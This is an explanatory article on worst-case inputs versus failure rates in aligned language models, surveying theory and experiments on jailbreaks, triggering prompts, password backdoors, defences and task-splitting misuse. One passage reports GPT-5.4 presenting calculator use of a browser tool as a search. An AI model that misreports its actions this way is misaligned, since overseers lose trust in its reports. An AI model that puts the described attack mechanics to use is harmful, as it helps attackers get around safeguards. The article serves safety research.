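# Worst-case inputs and deployment failure rates in aligned AI models

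## What is the difference between a worst-case input and a failure rate?

An aligned model is an AI model trained to pursue what its developers and users intend and to avoid harmful behaviour, such as helping someone build a weapon or lying about its own work. A model can be called aligned even if this training didn't work perfectly. One common way to judge how well it worked is to look for the worst thing that any input can make the model do. Another is to count how often the model misbehaves on the inputs that people actually send. Both methods are legitimate, and they can rank the same two models in opposite orders.

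A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given an input, such as a question together with the developer's instructions and the conversation so far, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the response is complete. The model therefore has a probability distribution over answers to each input, and it may refuse a request once and comply when given the same input again.

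Safety training changes the numbers inside a model to make harmful responses less probable, often far less, but it uses a finite set of examples and usually optimises an average over them. As a result, a model can behave well on average over its training distribution and still produce highly undesirable outputs on very rare inputs, which is the starting point of *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024).

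### The basic quantities

The *elicitation probability* of an input x, written p(x), is the probability that one sampled response to x shows a chosen behaviour. A grader, either a person or a model, decides whether a response shows it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use the term in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* and base a forecasting method on this probability.

Often p(x) is small but not zero. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 plainly harmful requests to five small open models. They used no jailbreaks, which are inputs written to get around a model's training to refuse. When Llama-3.1-8B always took the most probable next token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it sampled 10,000 responses to each request, it gave at least one harmful response to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the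 most resistant of the five, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. An automated judge scored the responses, and its rare false alarms add up over 10,000 samples, so the 10,000-sample figures may be somewhat inflated, but one refusal is still weak evidence about p(x).

Rewording a request can also change p(x) greatly. Angell and colleagues used another model to reword each request 25 times in ordinary, non-adversarial ways. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimated p(x) rose from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand under the worst rewording. Because p(x) can differ this much between similar inputs, any assessment of a whole model depends heavily on how one combines the p(x) of many inputs.

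The *failure rate* combines them by averaging. If D is a distribution over inputs, and D(x) is the share of queries that are exactly x, then

failure rate over D = sum over all x of D(x) × p(x)

Multiplying the failure rate by the number of queries gives the expected number of failures. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses this calculation to argue that models with similar benchmark scores may differ by an order of magnitude in expected failures at deployment scale. The paper also recomputes the rate under broader definitions of failure, some of which count gibberish, and the ratios between the models change. A failure rate therefore depends on the model, the input distribution and the grader.

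The *worst case* takes a maximum instead:

worst case over S = the largest p(x) for any x in the set S

The worst case does not depend on D, so an input that nobody will ever send counts as much as one that arrives every minute. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) defines the same two quantities for machine learning in general, under the names expected risk and worst-case risk. The paper notes that random samples are enough to estimate the expected risk, whereas finding the worst-case risk by brute force means searching the whole input space, which may be exponentially large.

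Jones and colleagues define two more quantities, for n queries x₁ to xₙ drawn from a distribution. *Worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among those n queries. *Aggregate risk* is the probability of at least one failure when each query gets one response:

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p(x₁)) × (1 − p(x₂)) × … × (1 − p(xₙ))

Each bracket is the chance that one query passes without a failure, and the product is the chance that all of them do, assuming the draws are independent. Suppose that 1,000 queries each have p = 0.001. The worst-query risk is only 0.001, but the aggregate risk is about 63%. If instead one query has p = 0.63 and the other 999 have p = 0, the aggregate risk is again 63%, but it all comes from one query that a developer could find and fix. Jones and colleagues found cases like the first in their own tests, where the aggregate risk was high even though no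 individual query had a high elicitation probability.

Aggregate risk, the chance of at least one harmful output, roughly equals the expected number of harmful outputs only when that number is far below 1. A footnote in Angell and colleagues uses this approximation for a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of harm, where the expected number is 1. The true chance of at least one harmful output is about 63% a day, so more than a third of days pass without a failure and others bring two or three. The distinction matters less over many days. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) says that large-scale use can make low-probability events "eventual certainties".

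### Existence, findability and frequency

A *triggering input* is an input on which the model shows the behaviour with at least a stated probability, such as one half. Whether such an input exists, whether anyone can find it, and how often it turns up in use are separate questions, but people regularly treat an answer to one as an answer to another.

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) proves mathematically that, under certain assumptions, triggering prompts exist. How easily they can be found depends on who is looking, what access they have and how long they search, while how often they come up in deployment depends on what people type.

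Wu and Hilton give an example that separates whether a harmful input exists, whether it can be found, and how often the model produces harmful output. Their model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, where SHA-256 is a standard function that scrambles any text into a 256-bit number, and one particular output is defined as harmful. Some input almost certainly produces that output, because there are vastly more possible inputs than outputs, but finding one is computationally infeasible. The frequency of the harmful output is still easy to estimate. If the hash is treated as random, the chance is 1 in 2²⁵⁶ per query, which is effectively never.

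Backdoors, which are hidden input patterns that switch a model's output, are a more worrying case. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that a malicious trainer can hide a backdoor in a classifier so that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the classifier from a clean one. In a construction from *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024), the model checks whether the input contains a password. If it does, the model gives the output the attacker wants, and otherwise it behaves like the original. Anyone who learns the password can use it, so a leak can quickly make a triggering input easy to find even though the model hasn't changed. Both papers show that a triggering input can exist where testing will not reveal it, but they concern deliberate sabotage and are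 not evidence that ordinary training leaves such passwords behind.

A failed search for bad inputs is poor evidence that none exist, because any attack gives only a lower bound on the worst case. Uesato and colleagues use the word *obscurity* for the gap between a model's true adversarial risk and the risk that a given attack uncovers. They re-tested several published defences for image classifiers with a stronger attack, and the accuracy of one defence fell from 75% in its original evaluation to 0%. The earlier attack had missed the bad inputs that the stronger one found.

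A successful search can also mislead if readers take it as evidence of how often a failure occurs. Jones and colleagues note that methods that optimise inputs to provoke a behaviour can find failures too rare to arise in practice and miss real ones by searching in the wrong place.

### Worst over which inputs, average over which traffic?

A worst case is defined relative to a set of inputs, S. S could be every string that fits into the model's input. This is the set that matters for whether a failing input exists, and no test can cover it. S could also be the strings that an attacker can find within set limits on time, money and attempts. Or it could be the strings seen in use, such as all of yesterday's queries, in which case the worst case is the worst-query risk for one day of traffic.

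The set of inputs available to the attacker must be specified in the most detail. Security researchers specify it with a threat model, which *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes as assumptions about the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The paper argues that without a threat model, a claim that a defence works is often either impossible or trivial to refute.

The maximum never falls as S grows. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) uses this as a sanity check. A more powerful attacker can do anything a weaker one can, so if a defence appears to hold up better against the more powerful attacker, the evaluation was incomplete.

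The same paper notes that the figure usually reported as "adversarial robustness" is an average, not a worst case. Evaluators draw images at random, search near each one for the most damaging small change, and then average the results over the images. The attack success rate of a language model (the share of harmful goals that an attacker achieves within a stated number of attempts) is similar. It involves a hard search for each goal, followed by an average over a benchmark's list of goals, which need not resemble real traffic.

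Failure rates have the matching problem with D. The *deployment distribution* is the mix of inputs that a model receives in real use, and it includes whatever attackers send. *Ordinary traffic* is the part that comes from users who are not trying to make the model misbehave. If attackers account for a share a of all queries, then

deployment failure rate = (1 − a) × failure rate on ordinary traffic + a × failure rate on attackers' inputs

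Attackers are users too, so attacks on a live product are part of its real-world use. A successful jailbreak there is a deployment failure like any other.

In practice, D always covers only part of the traffic. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) report in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 used a browser tool as a calculator while presenting the action as a search at a rate of 35.2 per 100,000. They sampled ChatGPT conversations uniformly, but only from users who allow their data to be used this way, and they excluded temporary chats, enterprise accounts, conversations with file attachments and all API traffic. The rate therefore does not cover attacks made through the API.

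### Two invented models

Suppose that Model A fails on one ordinary query in a million, and that its failure probability never exceeds 0.001 on any input. Model B fails on one ordinary query in a billion, but it always fails on one secret string of perhaps forty random characters. Suppose also that all failures are equally harmful and that each model receives a billion queries a day. That volume is realistic. *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a summary from the United Nations University, gives about 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT by mid-2025.

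While the string stays secret, Model A fails about 1,000 times a day and Model B about once. B's failure rate is a thousand times lower, but its worst-case failure probability over all strings is a thousand times higher, at 1 compared with A's 0.001.

Testing on ordinary traffic would favour B and give no hint of the string. A replay of a million past conversations would produce, on average, one failure from A and a thousandth of a failure from B. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) acknowledges that its own replay method is unlikely to catch a once-in-ten-million failure in a run of a million conversations. For that reason the company presents the method as a complement to red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

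Then somebody publishes the string, and 2,000 people a day send it to Model B. For a fair comparison, suppose another 2,000 people a day send Model A its own worst input.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate on ordinary traffic | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion |
| Highest p(x) over all strings | 0.001 | 1 |
| Expected failures a day, string secret | about 1,000 | about 1 |
| Expected failures a day, 2,000 people sending the worst input | about 1,002 | about 2,001 |

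The order has reversed, though only the traffic has changed. The break-even point is just 1,000 senders a day, or one query in a million. Wu and Hilton warn of this kind of shift, in which rare bad inputs can become much more likely once someone chooses them adversarially.

Model A's ceiling of 0.001 applies to only one response. Someone who sends A's worst input 1,000 times has a 63% chance of at least one failure, and after 3,000 tries the chance is 95%. If the harm comes from information that an attacker needs to obtain only once, a patient attacker does almost as well against A as against B. Reports of a worst-case figure should therefore include the number of attempts as well as the set of inputs.

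B's worst-case failure is also easier to fix, which the table doesn't show. B's developer can block the published string on the day it leaks, which brings B back to about one failure a day. A's developer has no particular string to block, because A's thousand failures are scattered over ordinary queries. But blocking works only if B has one such string, or at most a handful. If people can produce new ones faster than the developer blocks them, B's low failure rate on ordinary traffic will not protect it for long.

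## Does theory prove that an aligned model must have a triggering input?

The main theorem on the subject proves that a triggering input exists, but only for models in which training has left a badly behaved component with some positive weight, however small. Whether real models contain such a component is an empirical question, and the evidence so far is indirect. A much simpler argument, which needs almost no assumptions, shows that every harmful response always has a nonzero probability, but it doesn't show that any input makes harm likely.

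### Some probability for every response

A language model gives each possible next token a score. A function called the softmax turns these scores into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Any finite power of e is positive, so every token gets a positive probability. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so every finite response, harmful or not, has a positive probability after every input.

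In theory, a language model gives every possible text a positive probability, but deployed products do not always do so. Many services discard the least probable tokens before drawing one, and computers round extremely small numbers to zero. Even if every text did have a positive probability, this would not prove that a triggering input exists. Suppose a model makes each sentence harmful with probability 0.001, whatever text came before. A run of 100 harmful sentences then has probability 10⁻³⁰⁰, which is positive, yet no prompt can raise the chance that the next sentence is harmful above 0.001.

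The softmax argument reflects a real property of safety training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method, rewards a model for responses that people prefer and penalises it for drifting from an earlier version of itself. The ideal solution multiplies each response's earlier probability by an exponential of its reward, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. A very low reward makes a response very improbable but cannot make it impossible. Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, argue that the drift penalty keeps harmful answers possible after alignment. Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, call this kind of training "support-preserving", where the support is the set of outputs with a probability above zero.

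Dutt and colleagues also looked for a "harm floor" in practice. They put safety filters around a range of current models and found that as they gave the filters more queries, the rate of harmful outputs fell and then levelled off above zero. This is weak evidence, because they used a keyword test to identify harmful outputs, and such a test can produce a floor by itself if it flags some harmless answers. Even a real floor under the average rate would not show that any single input makes harm likely.

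### A mixture of good and bad behaviour

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, by Yotam Wolf and colleagues, contains the stronger result. Its framework gives every sentence a behaviour score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) on one dimension at a time, such as politeness. A model's behaviour after a prompt is the expected score of the next sentence that it produces. Wolf and colleagues then write the model's probability distribution over whole texts, P, as a mixture:

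P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

P₋ is a badly behaved component and P₊ a well-behaved one. They are like two authors, one of whom is chosen at random before a text begins and writes all of it. The bad author is chosen with probability α.

The theorem requires α to be above zero and places two further conditions on the components. The number β measures how easily they can be told apart. In text drawn from P₋, the logarithm of the ratio of each new sentence's probability under P₋ to its probability under P₊ must average more than β, however long the text already is. The negative number γ measures how bad P₋ is. After any prompt, the expected score of P₋ must be γ or lower.

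Under these conditions, Theorem 1 states that for every ε above zero there is a prompt after which the whole model's expected score is below γ + ε. A prompt of the following length is enough, counted in sentences and with natural logarithms:

length = (1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

If every sentence scores either −1 or +1, an expected score can easily be converted into an elicitation probability. With γ = −1 and ε = 0.1, the guaranteed score is below −0.9, so the next sentence is bad with a probability above 95%. With a milder component, say γ = −0.2, and the same ε, the guaranteed probability is only above 55%, but the prompt still counts as a triggering input at a threshold of one half.

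### Why a few sentences are enough

The proof is Bayes' rule applied to the two imaginary authors. A reader who sees the start of a text s can update the odds that the bad author is writing:

odds of P₋ after s = α/(1 − α) × P₋(s)/P₊(s)

A mixture model follows this formula when it continues a text because of how conditional probabilities work. Each sentence typical of P₋ multiplies the odds by about e^β. The prompt only has to look like something the bad author would have written and the good author would not; it does not need to persuade the model of anything.

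Wolf and colleagues estimate that log 1/α lies between 18 and 30 and β between 5 and 20 for models of the LLaMA family. At 18 and 5, the values in those ranges that make the bad component least rare and hardest to distinguish, the weight of P₋ grows like this:

| Bad sentences in the prompt | Log odds of P₋ | Weight of P₋ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −18 | 0.0000015% |
| 1 | −13 | 0.0002% |
| 2 | −8 | 0.03% |
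| 3 | −3 | 5% |
| 4 | +2 | 88% |
| 5 | +7 | 99.9% |

For ε = 0.1, the formula gives (18 + 2.3 + 1.4)/5, or about 4.3 sentences. Across both full estimated ranges, the result varies from 1.1 to 6.7. The model's behavior seems to change very little over the first two bad sentences and then switch within the next two, so a test that stopped at two would be very misleading.

Making the bad component rarer increases the guaranteed length only slightly. If training made the component a million times rarer, log 1/α would rise by 13.8 and the guaranteed length would rise by 2.8 sentences. A developer would have to reduce α to about 10⁻²¹⁷⁰ to raise that length to 1,000 sentences by this method alone.

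The condition on β concerns an average over texts drawn from P₋. At least one text must do as well as the average, so a suitable prompt exists, which completes the proof. A further theorem in the paper strengthens this result from one prompt to most prompts drawn from P₋. With the same α, β and ε, between 9 and 40 sentences drawn at random from P₋ are enough to misalign the model nine times in ten, depending on how much the evidence varies from one text to another. Drawing these sentences requires access to P₋, which Wolf and colleagues acknowledge nobody can extract from a real model.

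### System prompts, conversations and best-of-n

Developers usually put a fixed block of instructions, called a system prompt, before every conversation. In this framework, well-behaved instructions are evidence for P₊, and the attacker has to outweigh them. Theorem 2 shows that the extra text needed grows in proportion to the length of the instructions, plus a smaller term that grows with the square root of that length. With the values that Wolf and colleagues measured for one behaviour, and a 90% guarantee, a system prompt of ten sentences adds about 19.5 sentences to the attacker's prompt. This makes the attack harder but doesn't prevent it if the attacker has room for the longer prompt.

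A conversation works similarly. If a user opens with a crude request and the model refuses, the refusal becomes part of the text and counts as evidence for P₊. The user must then supply enough bad text to outweigh everything the model has said so far, so the total guaranteed to be enough grows with the length of the model's replies. A user who opens with a long message instead avoids needing most of this extra text.

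Best-of-n selection draws n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest behaviour score. A long enough prompt defeats it by making all n responses bad, so that even a perfect judge has no good response to choose. By Theorem 4, this prompt must be (log n)/β sentences longer than one that makes a single response bad. With β = 5, choosing the best of 1,000 responses adds only 1.4 sentences to the required prompt length.

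### The experiment on Llama 2

Wolf and colleagues tested the mechanism mainly on Llama 2 13B chat, an open model from Meta trained with RLHF. They could not extract the model's components, so they made a stand-in for P₋ by fine-tuning (further training) a copy of the model on statements that express a bad trait. They did this for two traits, low agreeableness and hostility to immigration. Both are attitudes, which are quite different from giving dangerous technical help.

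They drew ten prompts of at least ten sentences from the stand-in and fed them to the ordinary chat model. After each sentence they sampled 32 responses and classified each one by hand, judging by its first sentence alone. For agreeableness, the curve they fitted predicted that the model's behaviour would change after about three sentences, and it did change at roughly that length. The default system prompt delayed the change by about one sentence.

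The result is complicated by the paper's appendix, which describes two versions of the stand-in. One produced its bad statements as plain text, and the other laid them out in the model's chat format. The prompts that misaligned the model came from the second. With the plain version, the chat model kept behaving well, which is why Wolf and colleagues could use it as their example of P₊ when they estimated β. So a string of bad sentences wasn't enough without the right format. This is consistent with the theory if the plain version does not resemble any component with a large enough weight. But explaining the result this way after the fact makes the theory harder to test, because a failed prompt never counts against it.

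The same experiment on the version of Llama 2 without RLHF gave a β about five times smaller. Wolf and colleagues tentatively conjecture that RLHF makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to tell apart from good behaviour. If so, the second effect offsets part of the benefit of the first. When β rises fivefold, log 1/α must also rise fivefold to keep the prompt length roughly the same, so a bad component with a weight of one in a hundred would have to become one in ten billion.

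### Does a real model contain such a component?

Any distribution over texts can be split into two components, so the mixture formula alone is not a restriction. The theorem also requires one component to have positive weight and stay bad, which rules out the invented model with independent sentences. That model's texts with N harmful sentences in a row have a total probability of 0.001 to the power N. This shrinks towards zero as N grows, so no component with positive weight stays bad indefinitely. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to the model, even though its softmax gives every harmful text some probability.

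As evidence for the mixture, Wolf and colleagues show that a simple classifier can separate good statements from bad ones using LLaMA models' internal representations, with about 95% accuracy averaged over 100 behaviours. This is limited evidence, because a model that refuses reliably must also represent the difference between good and bad.

Better evidence comes from in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) trained small models on synthetic text from five random sources in equal shares, so they knew the true mixture. A curve derived from Bayes' rule recovered roughly equal weights. When they fitted it to the first 5% of the data, it also predicted the rest better than three rival curves, with an error of 0.049 against 0.062 for the next best.

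Arora and colleagues then imitated safety training on a small scale by fine-tuning the models on only one of the five sources. Modest amounts of fine-tuning sharply changed the weights of the sources but not what the models knew about each one, so examples in the prompt could bring the suppressed sources back. Enough fine-tuning did prevent this, and larger models needed more of it. The fitted curve gave a similar result when they compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after its own post-training. Alignment had lowered the initial weight of harmful behaviour, but the model could still learn that behaviour from examples in its prompt.

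This is roughly what we would expect if safety training mostly lowers α. It doesn't prove that real models are mixtures, because the rival curves fitted the fine-tuned toy models slightly better than the Bayesian curve did. It also suggests that heavy enough training can change the component itself, which the theorem doesn't rule out.

### How much do the other conditions matter?

Theorem 1 requires P₋ to stay bad after every prompt, but its proof uses this condition only at the prompt that it constructs, so a component that stays bad in the middle of its own typical text is enough. The full requirement looks implausible, since an author who writes like a bully for five sentences may well apologise in the sixth. A more serious limitation is that the score covers only the next sentence, whereas many of the worst harms, such as working instructions for a weapon, take pages of competent text.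 Wolf and colleagues note that one could score paragraphs instead, with different values for α and β, but nobody has estimated those values, and the count of 4.3 sentences does not carry over to them.

The existence of a triggering prompt depends less on evidence continuing to accumulate than the theorem suggests. Suppose that after some bad text the two components begin to predict almost the same next sentence. The odds then stop changing, and P₋ may never take over, but the model misbehaves anyway because P₊ now produces what the bad component would produce. Pinsker's inequality makes this precise: if the average log ratio drops to 0.005, the expected scores of the two components differ by at most 0.1. So either β stays above 0.005 for long enough and the theorem's construction works, or some shorter prompt makes both components behave badly. A triggering prompt exists in both cases, so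 existence requires only α and γ.

The prompt is short only if β is large. At β = 0.005, its length rises from 4.3 sentences to about 4,300, or some 87,000 tokens if a sentence averages 20 tokens. Llama 2 could read only about 4,000 tokens at once, though many newer models accept far more. Wolf and colleagues also consider an intermediate case, in which β declines as a power of the text's length. If β declines with the square root of the length, the prompt grows from 4.3 sentences to about 19.

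More recent work on real models supports the idea of accumulation. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) tested five domains where examples in the prompt can change a model's persona. As the number of examples grew, the model's apparent belief in the new persona followed an S-shaped curve, with little change at first and then a sudden switch, much as in the table above. Activation steering, which adds a chosen vector to the model's internal state while it runs, moved the switch point by a predictable amount.

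That second finding bears on Wolf and colleagues' recommendation of methods like steering as an alternative to training and prompting alone. If steering only changes the starting odds, a fixed amount of it forces an attacker to supply more examples, but it would not remove the triggering input unless the attacker needed more examples than fit in the model's context window.

A cap on prompt length could work for the same reason, as Wolf and colleagues point out. But at the values in the table, the cap would have to be about four sentences, which would make most products useless. Triggering prompts shorter than the cap may still exist, because the theorem gives only a sufficient length. The theorem also covers only a model with fixed weights. Apart from best-of-n selection, it does not account for a separate filter that blocks inputs or outputs, so a product can lack a triggering input even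 if its model has one.

### A theorem without the mixture

Su and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They split a prompt into a concept, which is what the user wants to know about, and a query, which is the wording around it. The attacker can change only the query. For a harmful concept, the model counts as jailbroken when the total probability of harmful answers reaches a threshold p. This threshold can be far below one half, because an attacker who can keep asking needs only about 1/p attempts on average to get a harmful answer.

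Two assumptions carry most of the weight. Alignment must leave the harmful answers possible, as in the softmax argument, and the attacker must be able to find wordings that shift the model's distribution over answers a certain distance towards harm. The theorem then gives a minimum probability that the attacker succeeds against a model drawn from those that training might produce:

probability of a jailbreak ≥ 1 − c × t

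Here t shrinks as the attacker's reach grows and as harmful answers make up a larger share of the possible answers. The factor c measures how tightly training has concentrated the possible models in the safest region, compared with an even spread over all distributions of answers. If t = 0.001, the attacker succeeds at least 99% of the time when c = 10, but when c = 1,000 the lower bound is zero, which rules out no success rate.

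The purpose of safety training is more or less to raise c, and c could be very large when there are many possible answers. Su and colleagues' title for this result, "Jailbreak is unavoidable", therefore claims more than the formula shows for a well-trained model. They also assume the attacker's reach, whereas Wolf and colleagues derive it from the mixture.

The diagnosis behind the theorem, that the drift penalty keeps harmful answers available, led to a useful experiment. Su and colleagues changed the penalty for harmful requests so that it compared the model's answer with the earlier model's answer to a safer version of the same request, and no longer pulled towards harmful answers. Averaged over ten kinds of attack and one plain request, the success rate fell from 42% with ordinary preference training to 37% on the benchmark HarmBench, and from 28% to 21% on AdvBench. So the penalty seems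 to account for part of the problem, but most of the attacks that worked before still worked.

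## When could a model have no triggering input, or one that nobody can find?

A program that ignores its input and always prints "I can't help with that" never gives harmful help, so not every model has a triggering input. The theorem of Wolf and colleagues doesn't apply to this program, because it has no badly behaved component for a prompt to bring out. A real language model would also have no triggering input if its weights made the refusal almost certain after every input.

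It is harder to say whether a useful model can have no triggering input. Even a program that refuses every request isn't fully safe. *ALERT* (2024), a safety benchmark, gives the example of a user who asks how to buy and take illegal drugs. A better answer than a bare refusal would warn about addiction and advise the user to seek medical help. If the grader counts withholding such safety advice as harm, the program fails whenever someone needs it.

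Real models that are safer also tend to refuse more harmless requests. *Blind Refusal* (2026) cites a study of 32 leading models by Cui and colleagues, which found a rank correlation of 0.89 between a model's safety score and its rate of refusing harmless requests. The study compares existing models, so it doesn't prove that a developer cannot improve safety and reduce these refusals at the same time.

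*Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect some imperfection. Its theorem treats inputs as points in a continuous space and the model as a real-analytic function, a function so smooth that its values on one small region determine its values everywhere connected to that region. A model that exactly matched a perfect refusal throughout one region of harmful inputs would therefore have to refuse harmless inputs too. But the theorem rules out only an exact match, so a model within one part in a billion of a perfect refusal could have no triggering input in that region and still be useful elsewhere. Real prompts are also separate strings of tokens, which do not form continuous regions.

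### What a useful model would need

A developer can restrict the inputs to a set small enough to test in full. If a bank's assistant accepts only 1,000 fixed questions, a tester can try each one many times, but users can no longer type what they like. Free-form prompts can't all be tested this way, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ possible prompts of ten tokens.

A developer can instead accept free text and alter it slightly. A defence called SmoothLLM randomly changes characters in several copies of the prompt and combines the model's responses. Its guarantee assumes that an attack always fails once k or more of its characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) argues that this rarely holds in practice, because the success rates of the attacks it examined fell gradually as more characters changed. The paper makes the more realistic assumption that the attack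 fails with high probability. However, the new guarantee depends on measurements of known attacks, and a future attack may survive the changes better.

Another option is to check the outputs. A perfect checker would block every harmful response, but a real one makes mistakes, so the attacker needs an input that produces a harmful response the checker accepts.

Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, found a way to limit the effect of every possible prompt. Their method, VALID, pairs a capable model with a small guide model trained only on text about the intended subject, such as medical questions and answers. The capable model proposes a response y to the prompt x. VALID then compares the probability that the capable model gave to y with the probability that the guide gives to y without seeing the prompt. It releases y only if the first is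 at most 2^(kN) times the second, where N is the length of y in tokens and k is a setting that makes the test looser or stricter. After T rejected proposals it gives no answer. For every prompt x, therefore,

probability of releasing y ≤ T × 2^(kN) × guide's probability of y

Nothing on the right-hand side depends on the prompt, so no attack can raise this limit.

The guarantee makes the model somewhat less useful. Emde and colleagues tested three narrow subjects, with k set so that VALID wrongly rejected 10% of the on-topic examples. In each case, 95% of the off-topic test responses had a limit below 10⁻¹⁰. On the medical benchmark PubMedQA, the unrestricted model scored 73.4%. The score fell to 66.7% when the limit for every off-topic test response had to be 10⁻⁵ or lower, and to 47.7% when it had to be 10⁻¹⁰ or lower.

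The limit also applies to each response separately. If a harmful answer can be worded in a trillion ways and each wording has a limit of 10⁻¹⁰, the limits add up to 100, so they don't bound the chance that one of them appears. The guide also scores a response without using the question. In Emde and colleagues' example, "Once a year" is a good answer about tax reports but a terrible one about showers. They conclude that VALID probably cannot align a model and only "shushes" it. A general assistant would be harder to protect this way, because its guide would have to treat text about chemistry, medicine and computer security as normal, which would loosen the limits on dangerous answers in those fields.

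### Changed aims, false facts and harmless pieces

Some triggering inputs change a model's goals. For example, a model may start to bully after a prompt full of bullying. Other inputs give the model false information without changing its goals. A hospital's model might still be trying to treat a child but recommend a dangerous dose because a forged record gives the child's weight as 90 kg instead of 9 kg.

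To tell these cases apart, one can correct the false statement and run the model again. If the harmful response disappears, the false statement was probably responsible. If it remains, the input has probably changed the model's aims. Many jailbreaks combine both. For example, a user may falsely claim to be a licensed researcher and also set up a role-play that makes harmful answers seem expected.

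A useful model cannot be immune to false claims, because its input is its only access to the situation behind a request. If a toxicologist and a poisoner send exactly the same words, the model is equally likely to give any particular response to either of them. It can refuse both, help both, or sometimes refuse and sometimes help, but it cannot help only the toxicologist. So any model that acts on claims it cannot verify will have inputs that lead to harm in some circumstances. The argument assumes only that a harmful case and a legitimate one can look identical, so it applies even to a model with no bad component.

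Harm can also come from answers that are individually harmless, so a grader that reads one response at a time would find no triggering input. An attacker splits a forbidden task into innocent-looking parts, collects a capable model's answers and assembles them elsewhere. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024) found that weak models succeeded at malicious tasks more often with help from a much more capable model than either kind of model did alone. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) found that splitting tasks this way gave only a modest gain on cybersecurity questions and a larger one on biology questions.

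If alignment refers to the results of a model's actions, both of these cases count as failures, because people are harmed. If it refers to the model's aims, a model that correctly answers a harmless chemistry question has done nothing wrong, whatever someone later does with the answer. A deceived model is usually not at fault either, but it has been careless if it recommends a lethal dose based on one implausible number, since avoiding harm includes taking more care when the stakes are higher.

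People who think that deception shouldn't count often compare models with humans, and the comparison can be persuasive. A careful pharmacist may fill a forged prescription that looks exactly like a real one, and nobody concludes that she wants to poison people. Better character wouldn't have helped her spot the forgery. Requiring a model to be impossible to deceive holds it to a standard that no human meets.

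But the comparison covers only deception. A meaningless string of characters won't persuade an honest pharmacist to hand out poison, but Emde and colleagues note that attackers have found strings that work on models when added to a wide range of requests, and that they can share these strings. The pharmacist can also phone the doctor, and she remembers the last suspicious customer. An attacker can try thousands of variants on fresh copies of a model with no memory of earlier attempts, and a variant that works on one copy will usually work on the others. Perhaps humans would look just as fragile if someone could reset their memories and try again ten thousand times. Nobody can do that, so we learn little about how humans would do under the same test from how rarely they fail in this way.

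### How a rare failure can be close by

A model that very rarely fails can still fail on an input close to one it handles well. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) shows how this happens in image classifiers, which receive an image as a list of n numbers.

Take an image that the classifier labels correctly and add random Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with standard deviation σ to each number. Suppose that the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat. Only one direction leads straight to the boundary, and the noise causes an error only if it reaches far enough in that direction. The amount of noise in any one direction follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, however large n is. If the classifier gets a share μ of the noisy images wrong, then

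distance to the nearest error = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ)

Here Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction μ of the area to its left. It is negative when μ is less than one half, so the distance is positive. For an error rate of one in a million, the nearest error is about 4.75σ away.

The noise also moves the image in all the other directions, which causes no errors but makes the total change much longer, typically about σ√n. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has n = 150,528, so the total change is typically about 388σ. The nearest error is therefore about 82 times closer to the original image than a typical noisy image is, even though the classifier gets 999,999 of every million noisy images right. Random noise almost never moves the image far enough towards that error, but an attacker can work out the direction and follow it. Making errors a thousand times rarer would move the nearest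 one only from 4.75σ to about 6σ away.

Ford and colleagues found that most test images came close to the prediction, even though it assumes flat boundaries and those of real networks are not flat. In one example, an ImageNet classifier mistook 0.1% of the noisy versions of a panda picture for a miniature poodle. The noisy versions were typically 31.4 units from the original. The formula predicted an error at a distance of 0.246, and a targeted search found one at 0.189.

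Ford and colleagues also use a theorem that holds for error regions of any shape. It guarantees that at least half of the noisy images lie within −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. The guarantee covers only the noisy images, so the original clean image could be further away.

These results do not carry over directly to text. An image can change by a tiny amount in any direction, but a sentence changes by whole tokens. Ford and colleagues also assume that the noise leaves the correct answer unchanged, whereas adding the word "not" to a request can reverse the correct response. Real queries also do not resemble Gaussian noise around one prompt. Finally, the formula treats every input as either right or wrong, but a language model may have a small chance of failing on every input, with no triggering input at any distance.

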